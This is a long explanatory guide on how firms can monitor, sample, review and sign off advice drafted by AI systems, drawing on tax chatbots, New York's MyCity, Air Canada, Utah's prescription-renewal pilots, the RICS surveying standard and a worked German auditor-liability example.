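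H&R Block's chatbot also wrongly answered that the wash sale rule applied to cryptocurrency, according to Accounting Today's *Intuit, H&R Block tax AIs critiqued on accuracy*. This rule stops investors from deducting a loss if they buy the same investment back shortly afterwards. Neither of H&R Block's errors came from a recent change in the law, so a team that only watched for new legislation would have missed both.

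Intuit, which owns TurboTax, changed its chatbot after the test. Fowler tried it again and still got irrelevant answers about a quarter of the time, according to *Taxation*, from New York's society of accountants (NYSSCPA). H&R Block disputed that it had a serious problem, telling Shaw in *Do Not ‘Solely Rely’ on AI Tax Advice, Says Taxpayer Advocate* that its staff monitored questions and feedback daily and hadn't seen a significant number of incorrect or irrelevant answers. The company may have been right about its typical customer, who probably asks easier questions than a journalist looking for weaknesses. But a student who files an unnecessary return in Arizona is unlikely to complain, because she doesn't know the advice was wrong.

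Changes in the law were a bigger factor in the errors found by later tests of general-purpose chatbots. In NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, chatbots rejected a deduction for $10,000 of overtime pay, which Congress had recently made deductible. They also told users to file in the wrong state, much as H&R Block's chatbot had two years earlier. In CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?*, a tax professor said the tax agency's own website adds to the problem because it has to keep pages that were true in 2020 alongside those for 2025. These tests covered different products, so they don't show whether the TurboTax and H&R Block chatbots have improved.

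### Why the errors lasted

It was often unclear which of two groups was responsible for an answer. In Boston, the drug's code changed in one system, but the alert that depended on it was in another. Air Canada published contradictory versions of a refund policy in two places. In New York, people updated the chatbot's content, but it was less clear who had to make sure its answers were right. When the auditors asked for a list of MyCity's project managers and their responsibilities, the technology office supplied only generic role descriptions.

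Users couldn't catch these errors, because they ask for advice on matters they don't know. Moffatt learned of the error only after trying to claim the refund. A shop owner who reads that she may refuse cash might not learn that this is wrong until the city fines her. The head of New York's restaurant association told Reuters that the chatbot "defeats the purpose" if he has to ask his lawyers whether an answer is correct.

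None of these faults produced an error message either. The thyroid alert's software was working normally, but it treated patients with an unfamiliar drug code as if they weren't taking amiodarone. Wright and colleagues consider alerts that fail to appear particularly hard to detect. An alert that appears too often annoys doctors and leaves a record each time they dismiss it, while a missing alert leaves no such record.

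A single fault can also affect everyone who asks the same question. A chatbot that misunderstands the wash sale rule can mislead customers across the country, while an accountant who makes the same mistake misleads only her own clients. In a rule-based system, one good test will reveal the error every time, but a language model's answers can vary, as MyCity's did. If a chatbot gets a question wrong three times in ten, a tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing the error. Asking five times cuts that chance to about 17%, provided the answers are independent.

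### Was "set and forget" the cause?

Neglect by the operator after launch may explain the Air Canada case, and it fits the minimum wage error, since someone should have checked that answer when the wage rose. It doesn't fit the other cases well. The thyroid alert failed because of a change to a connected system. New York reviewed its chatbot weekly, and H&R Block says that its staff monitored questions every day.

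The table separates errors the operator could have prevented by tracking changes in law or policy from errors that needed another kind of check.

| Wrong answer | Cause | Would tracking rule changes have prevented it? | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thyroid alert for new amiodarone patients | Changed component | No | A test patient after every change to drug codes |
| New York's minimum wage is $15 | Changed law | Probably | Asking for the wage on the day it rose |
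| New York stores may refuse cash | Wrong at launch | No, the law was older than the chatbot | Testing against current city rules before launch |
| MyCity says it has no information, then answers the same question when asked again | Unreliable system, perhaps made worse by updates | No | Repeating questions, with small changes in wording |
| Bereaved passengers can claim after travelling | Unknown | Only if the policy had changed | Comparing the answer with the linked policy page |
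| The wash sale rule covers cryptocurrency | Never right | No | A tax specialist's check before launch |

The minimum wage is marked "probably" because correcting the city's web pages might not have corrected the chatbot. A language model can answer from its training even when its documents are current, as the German rheumatology chatbots sometimes did. After updating the page, the city would have had to ask the chatbot the question several times, in different words, to be reasonably confident that employers were getting the new figure.

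## Deciding which advice a person must approve before it goes out

Approval takes staff time and delays every client, including those whose answers were right. Users asked New York's business chatbot about 35 questions a day in the summer of 2025. An employee who spent five minutes on each answer could have approved them all in about three hours a day, but a shop owner who asked on a Friday night might have waited until Monday. The employee would also have had to look up the current minimum wage to notice that the chatbot had given the old one.

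A firm has four basic choices. A person can approve every answer before it goes out, or approve only those that the system or a rule flags as risky. Staff can check a sample afterwards, or the firm can send out answers unchecked. Many firms will want a mixture, such as approving all advice on evictions and sampling the rest.

The prescription pilot in Utah gives some idea of how well flagging works. TechTarget reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new lab work. Physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. If physicians had read only the flagged cases, they would have read 280 out of 1,000 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The other 720 would have gone straight to a pharmacy, including about 65 on which a physician would have wanted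 more information.

Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is out of date, so a firm can't rely on the system to flag stale answers. It is safer for people to decide in advance which answers to flag for review, based on the topic, the amount of money involved or the date of the last amendment.

### What decides the level of checking

Whether a person must approve advice before it goes out should depend mostly on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. A student who files an unnecessary tax return loses some time and perhaps a fee, but a patient who bleeds because a blood thinner was wrongly renewed may die, and a check the following week would come too late. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes different controls for different drugs on these grounds. The office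 wants to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of drugs the chatbot can renew. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, the chatbot would have to ask about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and pass the case to a physician if the patient answers yes to any question. The patient would also have to see a physician at about day 90.

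Clients are good at spotting a wrong address or salary, so a firm can reasonably ask them to confirm such facts. But they seldom notice a wrong rule, as Moffatt's experience with Air Canada shows.

A recent change in the source standard is a reason to return to approving every answer on the changed subject for a while. Suppose the landlord's chatbot gives 2,000 answers a month and 2% of them concern tenants' objections. A lawyer would have had to approve 40 answers a month from 1 January 2025, which is much less work than finding the affected landlords later. She could have stopped once the chatbot had answered test questions on the new rule correctly.

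The number of outputs is harder to interpret, because approving 2,000 answers takes far more work than approving 40, but a faulty rule also reaches more people in a busy service. High volume is a good reason to look for a quicker check, but not to accept serious errors. These considerations might lead to the following levels in a few example cases.

| Advice | Likely harm from an error | Can the client spot it? | Recent change? | Reasonable level |
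|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which city office handles a shop licence | A wasted trip | Yes, on arrival | No | Unchecked |
| Renewing vitamin D tablets | Usually slight | Sometimes | No | Dip sample |
| Whether a tenant's email counts, in January 2025 | A lost court case | No | Yes | Approve every answer |
| The same question two years later | A lost court case | No | No | Approve unusual cases, sample the rest |
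| Renewing a blood thinner | Serious bleeding | Often too late | No | Approve every renewal |

### The surveyors' rule

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the RICS standard for deciding which advice a person must approve. The standard took effect worldwide on 9 March 2026. Surveyors and the firms RICS regulates must follow every requirement in it that uses the word "must". RICS will take the standard into account in disciplinary cases and thinks judges probably will too.

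The surveyor first tests for material impact by asking whether the AI system's output could influence the service and, if so, how, given the facts of the job. A summary she relies on when writing a report has a material impact. So does text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, or a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. Using AI to correct the spelling in a covering email probably doesn't.

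The member or firm makes this judgement itself, according to *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026). If it decides that the rules apply, it must record the decision and the reasons. The standard doesn't require it to record a decision that they don't apply, so a firm that wrongly reaches that decision may leave nothing for an inspector to examine. A careful firm would record its decision either way.

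Before using a system with a material impact, the firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the best tool for the task. It must keep a register that lists each system, its purpose, the date of first use and the date of the next review. It must also keep a separate register of risks and update it at least every quarter. The firm must tell clients in writing, in advance, when and why it will use AI.

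The surveyor then decides whether the particular output is reliable enough to use, and makes a written record of the decision that must contain five things. Suppose she is valuing a shop and an AI system has summarised its 60-page lease. Her record might look like this.

| What the decision must contain | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The scanned lease is complete and the parties haven't amended it. |
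| Key concerns about reliability, including the underlying data | The summary may omit a right to end the lease early. |
| The reason for each concern | Such rights are often in a schedule at the back, and that part of the scan is faint. |
| Whether anything could lessen each concern | Yes: read the schedule in the original, and compare all dates and rents with the summary. |
| The effect on overall reliability, and whether the output can reasonably serve its purpose | After these checks and one correction, the summary is suitable for the valuation. |

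A named and appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare this decision or supervise whoever does, such as a trainee, and must accept responsibility for using the output. If she concludes that the output isn't fit for its purpose, she must tell the client in writing and explain why. Clients can also ask for written information about the decisions on reliability.

None of the five items in the written decision expressly requires the surveyor to compare the summary with the lease, so she could complete them all from general knowledge of how AI systems fail. She would then have trouble showing that she had used the professional scepticism RICS expects, but the written decision is better evidence that she signed off the summary than that she reviewed it.

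Where a firm automates outputs or produces them in large numbers, RICS considers it "generally neither necessary nor proportionate" to scrutinise each one. The firm must instead check random dip samples "at regular intervals".

RICS doesn't define a high volume, set a sample size or say how long an interval may be. It also doesn't explain what a firm must do when a sample contains an error. *A new era for surveyors* (Cusack and Everett, 2025), a law firm's guide to the standard, also describes the duty without numbers. This is partly sensible, because the same standard covers every kind of surveying in every country, and a sample size that suits a large valuer would be too much work for a two-person practice.

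A more serious gap is that the exception depends on automation and volume, regardless of potential harm. A firm that automates valuations for mortgage lenders can claim it as easily as one that automates photo captions. The word "generally" lets RICS object in a bad case, but a firm shouldn't wait for that and can decide for itself that some automated outputs still need approval.

### How many answers to sample

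Suppose an outdated rule affects 0.5% of a chatbot's answers. Each randomly chosen answer then has a 99.5% chance of being unaffected. The chance that a sample of 100 contains only unaffected answers is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 61%. The sample will therefore include at least one affected answer only 39% of the time:

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

If an outdated rule affects 0.5% of answers, a firm needs to review a random sample of about 598 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one affected answer, because 0.995^598 is about 0.05. If the rule affects 2% of answers, 149 is enough.

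These sample sizes hardly depend on how many answers the firm issues, so checking 10% of answers is less likely to catch a problem at a small firm than at a large one. A service that issues 6,000 answers a month would check 600, which meets the 95% target. A service that issues 200 a month would check 20, and the chance of including an affected answer would be about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every outdated answer she sees. If she notices only seven in ten, the firm needs to check about 855 answers for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

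The interval between samples matters because clients keep receiving the wrong answer in the meantime. At 2,000 answers a month, ten clients get it each month. A firm that samples 100 answers a month has a 22% chance of missing the fault three times in a row, by which time 30 clients have had the wrong advice. Checking 25 a week takes about the same work and lets the firm act sooner on any fault it finds.

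Even if all 100 answers in a sample pass review, the true error rate could be close to 3%. At that rate, about one in twenty samples of 100 would contain no errors.

Sampling by topic can make finding an affected answer much more likely for the same effort. Suppose the firm sorts its answers into ten topics and checks ten from each, still 100 in all. Tenants' objections make up 2% of answers, and a quarter of those depend on whether the objection needs a signature, so 0.5% of all answers are affected, as before. Each answer drawn from that topic has a 25% chance of being affected, so the chance that the ten include at least one is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%, compared with 39% for the simple random sample.

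The gain comes from checking a larger share of the answers on a small topic, so it disappears if the fault is in a large one. If objections made up 40% of answers and the same 0.5% of all answers were wrong, ten answers drawn from that topic would include a wrong one only about 12% of the time. Firms can reduce the risk of missing a fault by splitting large topics and drawing more answers from subjects where the law has just changed.

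Test questions are quicker still, because the firm doesn't have to wait for a client to ask about the outdated rule. If the chatbot relies on 200 rules and each accounts for 0.5% of answers, a random sample of 200 client answers has a 63% chance of including one that used the outdated rule. A set of 200 test questions, one for each rule, always covers that rule, and staff can run the set before any client sees an answer. They should ask each question several times, because the chatbot may not give the outdated answer every time. If staff know that only Section 574b has changed, they can start with the question about emailed objections.

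This works only if the tester has the current answer and the question depends on the rule. Testers also can't write a test for a problem they haven't imagined, such as MyCity giving different replies to "NYC" and "nyc". Reviewing random samples of real conversations is still a better way to find such problems. Some regulators already require sampling, as Australia's ASIC does for digital financial advice.

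### Reducing approval in stages

Garfield.Law in England and Doctronic in Utah both started by having a person approve everything, and both planned to require less approval later. They differ in how clearly anyone has stated the evidence for making that change.

Before authorising Garfield.Law in 2025, the SRA asked how the firm would check quality and manage invented citations. The system can't propose case law, one of the riskiest tasks, and the firm had to monitor claims more closely during the launch. Its founder, Philip Young, is also its compliance officer, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*. Legal Futures reports that he would check only a sample of outputs once he was confident in the results, which he said the firm could measure with real-time analytics. The SRA's announcement gives no error rate or number of claims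 that would justify the change.

By June 2026 the firm said it had processed more than 600 claims and recovered around £500,000, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026). It had also won a trial, where a human barrister presented the case and thought the AI-drafted documents were good enough. But one win is weak evidence about the error rate, and so is the number of claims unless someone also counts the mistakes. If Young had read the documents in 600 claims and found no serious error, he could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of such claims contain one, which would be a solid reason to start sampling.

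Utah set out its stages of review in a contract with Doctronic. Press accounts of the stages differ, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, confirms Stanford FSI's description. Physicians review the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before they are issued and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the referred cases every quarter. The office can amend these terms in writing.

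The agreement lists measures for the first stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. In April 2026 the state told its Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second stage, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The letter gives no figure for that either, so officials must use their judgement to decide.

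The state did set minimum agreement rates for a second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. Physicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before issue, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. After that, Legion moves to monthly random samples. Doctronic would have missed the 98% threshold in its first five months, since only 97% of its renewals were approved by at least one of two physicians.

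Legion's first mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. A system with which physicians would disagree 3% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing by chance. It would almost certainly fail the second mark, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, because it would average about 30. But by then the patients in those 30 cases would already have their prescriptions.

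How the cases are spread also matters. The signed agreement counts 250 patients across Doctronic's whole list of about 190 drugs, which is little more than one per drug. Common medicines will account for most of the cases, and physicians may never see a renewal of some rare ones before the stage ends. Becker's Hospital Review instead reported a count of 250 for each class of medicine, which would have been a much stronger test. A firm can avoid the problem by reducing approval one topic at a time, once each has enough checked cases.

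This evidence also goes out of date. TechTarget reports that Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after a customer has accepted it and nobody examines the new version as closely. After such a change, the count of good renewals should restart, at least for drugs where an error would be serious.

Utah started other pilots before the first had finished. By October 2026, its programme also included the companies Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

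### The case against approving everything

The simplest objection to having a person approve everything is the cost. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each renewal, the review costs $5. Reviewing only 10% of renewals would reduce the average to 50 cents. In a legal case, a freelancer paid Garfield about £400 in fees to recover £7,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*. A few hours of a solicitor's time could have doubled that bill, and she would probably have given up if the claim had been for £300.

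An approval rule doesn't account for the harm to people who give up on getting advice. Paul Philip, the head of the SRA, made this argument when he authorised Garfield, pointing to the many people and small businesses who struggle to get legal help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. New patients there can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The office also cites research linking missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It therefore decided against making access to a patient's medical record a condition of renewing a prescription. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask for the record or offer a free video appointment, and note the reason if the patient declines both.

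Ordinary practice is also less careful than the comparison suggests. The office argues that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of many medicines without a prescriber's permission.

Doctors' organisations reply that a renewal is a clinical decision. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions put patients at risk without a physician's oversight. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that people who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal.

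The Utah office admits that the comparison with ordinary practice has limits. An emergency doctor can see the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, but Doctronic's system mainly has the patient's answers and a record of which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. Missing test results also matter most in long-term illness. Patients without a regular doctor could benefit most from the service, but they have nobody else who is likely to notice a wrong renewal.

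The promised benefits need evidence too. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious harm, but it had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Patients could already use the service at any hour and in several languages, even with physicians approving each request. The office could use this stage to measure how much delay and cost the approval adds for each drug. Few patients would be better off without approval if it adds an hour to a blood thinner renewal, but if it adds three days to a vitamin prescription, having physicians review a monthly sample is probably enough.

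## Checking a piece of AI-assisted advice

Once a firm has decided that a person must approve a piece of advice, that person needs a procedure for checking it. A good exercise is the case of the auditor from Prior and colleagues, who negligently certified a company's accounts on 10 March 2020 and caused it a loss of €1.2 million. The company asks its lawyer how much it can recover. Suppose an AI system drafts this reply:

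> The auditor overlooked irregularities that a careful audit would have revealed, so he is liable. Section 323 of the Commercial Code limits his liability to €1.5 million for a company like yours. Your loss is below this limit, so you can claim all of it.

The draft applies the wrong limit, because the limit for this audit was €1 million. Section 323 does exist, the draft quotes its €1.5 million limit correctly, and €1.2 million is below that figure. The table lists the reviewer's checks in order.

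| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims the conclusion depends on | A conclusion without support | A false claim that has a source |
| Open each cited source | An invented citation | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Compare the source with the claim | A misquotation or a missing condition | An accurate quotation from the wrong version |
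| Find the version that governs on the as-of date | Current law applied to old events, or old law to new ones | The wrong choice of date |
| Look for later amendments and pending changes | A change that reaches back, or one that will soon make the advice stale | A change in a place the reviewer didn't search |
| Match the advice to the client's facts | The right rule for a different kind of client | Facts the client left out or got wrong |
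| Redo the calculations | Slips in sums, dates and units | Correct sums with wrong inputs |
| Look for omitted issues and exceptions | A missed deadline, exception or further claim | An issue the reviewer has never heard of |

### From the claims to the sources

The reviewer starts by marking every claim that would change the conclusion if it were false. This draft has four: the auditor was negligent, his mistake caused the loss, the loss was €1.2 million, and the cap is €1.5 million. The draft also assumes, without saying so, that Section 323 covers this audit and that the quoted version applies to it. The reviewer should add both assumptions to her list, or she may never check them.

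Next she opens Section 323 herself. Journal of Accountancy's *Drafting an AI policy that actually works*, a column by a risk consultant at the insurance broker Aon, advises accounting firms to verify AI-generated research and citations in primary sources, such as the tax code or the accounting standards. An AI system's summary of the statute is not a substitute, since it may contain the same mistake as the draft. The review could stop here if the section didn't exist, but it does, so the draft passes this check.

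She then compares the text with the claim. The current Section 323 has three caps for ordinary negligence, as the amending act adopted by the Deutscher Bundestag shows. The cap is €16 million if the audited company has securities on a regulated market, €4 million if it is a bank or insurer without such securities, and €1.5 million for any other company. The client is an unlisted private company outside banking and insurance, so the draft's €1.5 million cap is correct and the draft passes this check too.

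### The version check

The reviewer has followed the draft's citation to the current statute. She now needs the text that governed an audit certified in March 2020, which can be hard to find. Prior and colleagues note that Germany has no official machine-readable database of past consolidated statutes, so they took theirs from a private website, buzer.de.

An old commentary is useful here, although it could mislead her about today's law. *Einzelfragen zur Haftung von Wirtschaftsprüfern* (2020), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), described the rule six months after the audit. The cap for negligence was then €1 million, or €4 million if the company was a stock corporation with shares on a regulated market, so the draft fails the check.

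The reviewer also has to read the act that changed the cap, to confirm that the old cap still governs the old audit. The act is dated 3 June 2021 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2021). Its new caps entered the Commercial Code on 1 July 2021 but apply only to audits of financial years that began after 31 December 2021. The 2020 certificate predates the change, so the client's limit is €1 million.

Suppose that in April 2022 another auditor certified a company's accounts for the calendar year 2021. A system that looks up the text in force that month will find the €1.5 million cap, but the old €1 million cap still applies because the financial year began before 2022. The reviewer won't find this transitional rule in Section 323, because it is in a different statute, the Introductory Act to the Commercial Code.

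After finding the right version of a rule, the reviewer still has to look for later changes. A legislature sometimes applies a new rule to past events, and a pending bill may soon make correct advice out of date. In July 2025 the German auditors' chamber (WPK, 2025) commented on draft legislation that contained a new liability rule, Section 324j. That September the government sent parliament a bill on the subject, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2464 hinsichtlich der Nachhaltigkeitsberichterstattung* (2025). The bill deals with companies' sustainability reports, so it is unlikely to affect a claim over the 2020 accounts. But the reviewer should check whether it became law and how it affects auditors' liability, particularly if the client also wants to know what its auditor would owe for a mistake in this year's work.

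### Facts, figures and exceptions

Depending on the client's facts, the draft's conclusion could still be right and the corrected one wrong. If the company had been a listed stock corporation in March 2020, the old cap would have been €4 million, and the company could have claimed the full €1.2 million. The draft would then have given the correct amount even though it used the wrong version of the law.

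The company's size also matters, because Section 323 covers audits required by law, and small companies didn't need one. In 2020 a company counted as small if it stayed within at least two of three limits: €6 million in total assets, €12 million in annual revenue and 50 employees. A small company that chose to have an audit would have had to rely on general contract law, and its agreement with the auditor might have set a different cap or none. The client in this example is large, but the reviewer should confirm that from its accounts. She also has to use the size limits for the right year, so she may need to return to the version check.

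The calculation is simple: the client can claim the loss or the cap, whichever is smaller.

Draft: the smaller of €1.2 million and €1.5 million = €1.2 million

Corrected: the smaller of €1.2 million and €1 million = €1 million

A reviewer who only repeats the draft's comparison will not catch its mistake. With a loss of €900,000, the mistake would do no harm because both versions of the law would give the same answer. With a loss of €2 million, the draft's figure would be €500,000 too high. The reviewer also needs to see how the client worked out the loss. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), a personal view by an executive at the insurer MetLife, recommends verifying any number used in a decision or report, because AI systems can get totals, percentages and date calculations wrong.

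Finally, the reviewer reads the whole of the old section to find what the draft left out. Under the old law, the cap didn't protect an auditor who intentionally broke his duties. If emails show that he knew about the irregularities, the client may be able to claim its full loss. The cap also applied to the audit as a whole, regardless of how many people worked on it or how many mistakes they made, so the client can't collect €1 million from each of two auditors. The draft also doesn't mention the time limit for suing. For a 2020 audit, the reviewer should raise this immediately, because a claim brought too late may be worth nothing.

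If she read the exceptions in the wrong version of the law, she would look for the wrong facts. The current text raises the cap for a company like this one to €12 million if the auditor was grossly negligent. The research service's account of the old law gives no higher cap for gross negligence. Working from today's text, she might spend days gathering evidence of gross negligence and still recover no more than €1 million.

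### Reading the draft and tracing its claims

A reviewer can read the draft first or form her own view first. Reading the draft first is quicker, but it influences which questions she asks. Here it may lead her to compare the loss with €1.5 million and then feel that she has checked the draft. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars trains its staff to watch for anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first figure they see, according to Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*.

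Answering the whole question before opening the draft would use up much of the time the AI saved. A reasonable compromise is to spend five minutes with the client's facts and write down what the answer probably depends on. For the auditor, that might be the financial year, the kind of company, whether the law required the audit, and whether he acted intentionally. It is better to write these as questions than to answer them, because a lawyer who knows today's cap by heart would write down €1.5 million, and the draft would seem to confirm it.

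The accounting firm Armanino uses a similar order when its staff write technical memos with an AI tool. Drew Armanino, who leads its AI practice, told Accounting Today that a senior might first set out the facts, then staff draft the memo, a manager reviews it and a partner does the final review. At each step, the person responsible ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed the work and agree with its conclusions. The box makes someone pause at each stage, but a reviewer can tick it without checking the relevant statute.

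Forvis Mazars expects its reviewers to trace a draft's content back to its sources. They must confirm that the draft reflects the underlying documents, that its citations are correct and current, and that it omits no material facts or exceptions. Then they compare it with the client's file and known risks, and consider whether the conclusions and any formulas are sound. Denny Ard, the firm's director of innovation, contrasts this with deciding that a document sounds reasonable and passing it on. An experienced professional must judge how far the review has to go.

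Tracing is clearly better than reading through for finding invented or distorted sources, but it can miss a citation to the wrong version of a source. In the auditor's case, a reviewer who clicks the draft's link to Section 323 will find that the claim matches the text. Even the firm's requirement that citations be current could mislead her, because the current text is the wrong one. She has to trace the claim to the version that governed the audit.

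Reading the draft through is still useful because tracing checks only the claims in the draft. It can't reveal a missing deadline or a contradiction between two paragraphs that are each correct on their own. It makes sense to trace the claims first and then read the whole draft once as the client would.

### One reviewer or two

At Armanino and Forvis Mazars, several people review the same piece of work. A second reviewer adds more if she can find errors that the first can't. Suppose the first reviewer finds 70 of every 100 serious errors. If the second finds 70% of the remaining errors, the two together find 91.

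Now suppose that both reviewers miss the same 20 of the 100 errors, because they use the same database of current statutes and neither thinks to look for older versions. Each still finds 70 errors when working alone, but all 70 are among the other 80, so together they find only about 79. The second reviewer would not help catch an error like the one in the auditor's case.

Audit firms already have a role for an independent reviewer. On higher-risk audits at Forvis Mazars, an engagement quality reviewer examines the significant judgements and conclusions, including whether the team followed the firm's policy on AI. The reviewer is a partner or managing director who didn't work on the audit. Wenzel Reyes, of the audit software company MindBridge, says this independence matters because someone who issued the report will naturally say he is comfortable with the rest of the work.

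A reviewer from outside the team won't necessarily take a fresh look at the law. Forvis Mazars also gives every finished piece of client work an independent review for reasonableness and compliance with professional standards. An award of €1.2 million is reasonable for a loss of €1.2 million, so the draft might well pass. The second reviewer would be more useful if she received the client's facts and the question before she saw the first reviewer's notes, and looked up the governing version of the law herself. That is too much work for every letter, but a claim worth more than a million euros justifies an extra hour.

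The reviewer must also know the field. Donny Shimamoto, an accounting consultant, compares using an unqualified reviewer to asking a tax partner to review an audit report. A tax partner could open Section 323 and redo the calculation, but might not think to ask whether the law required the audit.

These are the firms' own accounts of their procedures, and they give no figures for how many errors each reviewer finds.

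### A second AI system as checker

Software is well suited to some checks, such as looking up every cited section, comparing quotations with the source word for word, repeating the sums and listing claims that have no source. It can run these checks on every draft, including those a person will only sample. Much of this doesn't need a language model. If the firm's store records when each statute's text took effect, a simple program can compare 1 July 2021 with 10 March 2020 and flag the auditor's draft. The same program would miss the certificate from April 2022, because it doesn't account for the transitional rule.

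Asking a second language model whether the advice is right is much less reliable. Hom sometimes gives the same task to several AI tools and compares their answers. Somebody should find out why if the answers differ, but even answers that agree may share the same mistake, particularly about the date of the law.

Prior and colleagues' results put a lower limit on how often this happens. The auditor's case is one of 84 questions that require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. Without sources, ChatGPT-5.2 earned a perfect grade for applying the right version on 15 of them and Claude Opus 4.5 on eight. These are at most 23 different questions, so both models fell short of a perfect grade on at least 61.

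Two models can both be out of date, since both may have learned from text written before an amendment. On at least 71 of the 115 questions about later amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both gave an answer, but neither got the version fully right. The models come from different companies, so checking one model's advice with another company's model isn't enough.

The models in that study answered questions rather than checking drafts. A checker told specifically to compare dates might do better, as the models tested by Huang and colleagues did when given a hint. Giving the checker the right text helps more. With a store of dated statutes, Claude Opus 4.5 earned a perfect version grade on up to 56 of the 84 questions, seven times as many as without sources. A person would still have to catch the errors in the remaining third.

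The study's grading model was given the correct answers. Its grades matched the legal expert's closely on the final conclusion (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) but only moderately on whether an answer cited the right provisions (0.55). A firm reviewing new advice has no correct answer to give its checker, so it should expect the checker to be less reliable.

Hom also asks the AI system what it assumed and what it is unsure about. For the auditor's draft, a useful reply would be that it had used the current Section 323, and the reviewer would then know what to check. But if the system hasn't detected the problem with the date, it may not mention it. An AI checker can save a reviewer time on citations and sums, so she has more time to check which version of the rules the draft uses, the client's facts and whatever the draft omits.

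### What the drafter must hand over

A reviewer who receives only the finished letter has to reconstruct everything behind it. Reyes points out that a partner can ask a junior for the documents that led to a conclusion and follow the junior's reasoning, but can't do this with a language model. The person who used the AI therefore has to supply the documents and reasoning. In the auditor's case, a good handover might look like this.

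| What the drafter hands over | Entry in the auditor's case |
|---|---|
| Sources, with the version used | Section 323, text in force since 1 July 2021, copied from the official website |
| As-of date | Certificate dated 10 March 2020, for the 2019 financial year |
| Assumptions | The law required the audit; the company was not listed; the auditor did not act intentionally |
| Client facts given to the AI system | The loss and the date of the certificate, but not the company's accounts |
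| Parts the AI system wrote | The whole paragraph on liability, including the choice of statute |
| Prompts and checks so far | The question as typed; the drafter confirmed that Section 323 exists |

The reviewer can see the error from the first two entries, without opening anything, because the text took effect more than a year after the certificate. The drafter might even notice this herself while filling them in. The Journal of Accountancy column recommends keeping the prompts in the client's file, along with how staff verified the output and who reviewed it. Prompts can help explain an error. For example, if the drafter asked "What is the cap on an auditor's liability?" without giving a date, there was little in the prompt to indicate that an older version was needed.

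The drafter should mark all facts, figures and legal rules that came from the AI system, whoever wrote the final sentence. She may have rewritten the paragraph on liability in her own words but kept the €1.5 million figure. If she then marks the paragraph as her own work, the reviewer may assume that she looked up the figure. If the sources or the as-of date are missing, the reviewer should send the draft back, because she can't tell which version of the law to check it against.

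## Signing off and recording who is responsible

Suppose the reviewer in the auditor's case has corrected the cap to €1 million and the letter to the company is ready. Somebody now has to decide to send it and be named as the person who made that decision. Regulators in law, audit and surveying broadly agree that a professional is responsible for the work even if an AI system drafted most of it. They differ much more on what the professional must check before signing and what record she must leave.

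### What a signature commits the signer to

The English High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) sets out a lawyer's position. It dealt together with two cases in which lawyers had relied in court on decisions that don't exist.

In the first case, a man wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed its refusal to treat him as a priority. A trainee barrister drafted and signed his claim. She cited five invented cases and wrote that the council had a duty to house him during the review, although the statute only permits it to. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the cases came from. In the second case, a solicitor represented a client who was claiming £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. The client had done the legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and the solicitor had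 relied on it without checking it.

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check it against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. These include the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' collection of judgments. A lawyer who relies on somebody else's AI research has the same duty, as she would if she relied on a trainee's work. By signing, she vouches for the research as if she had done it herself.

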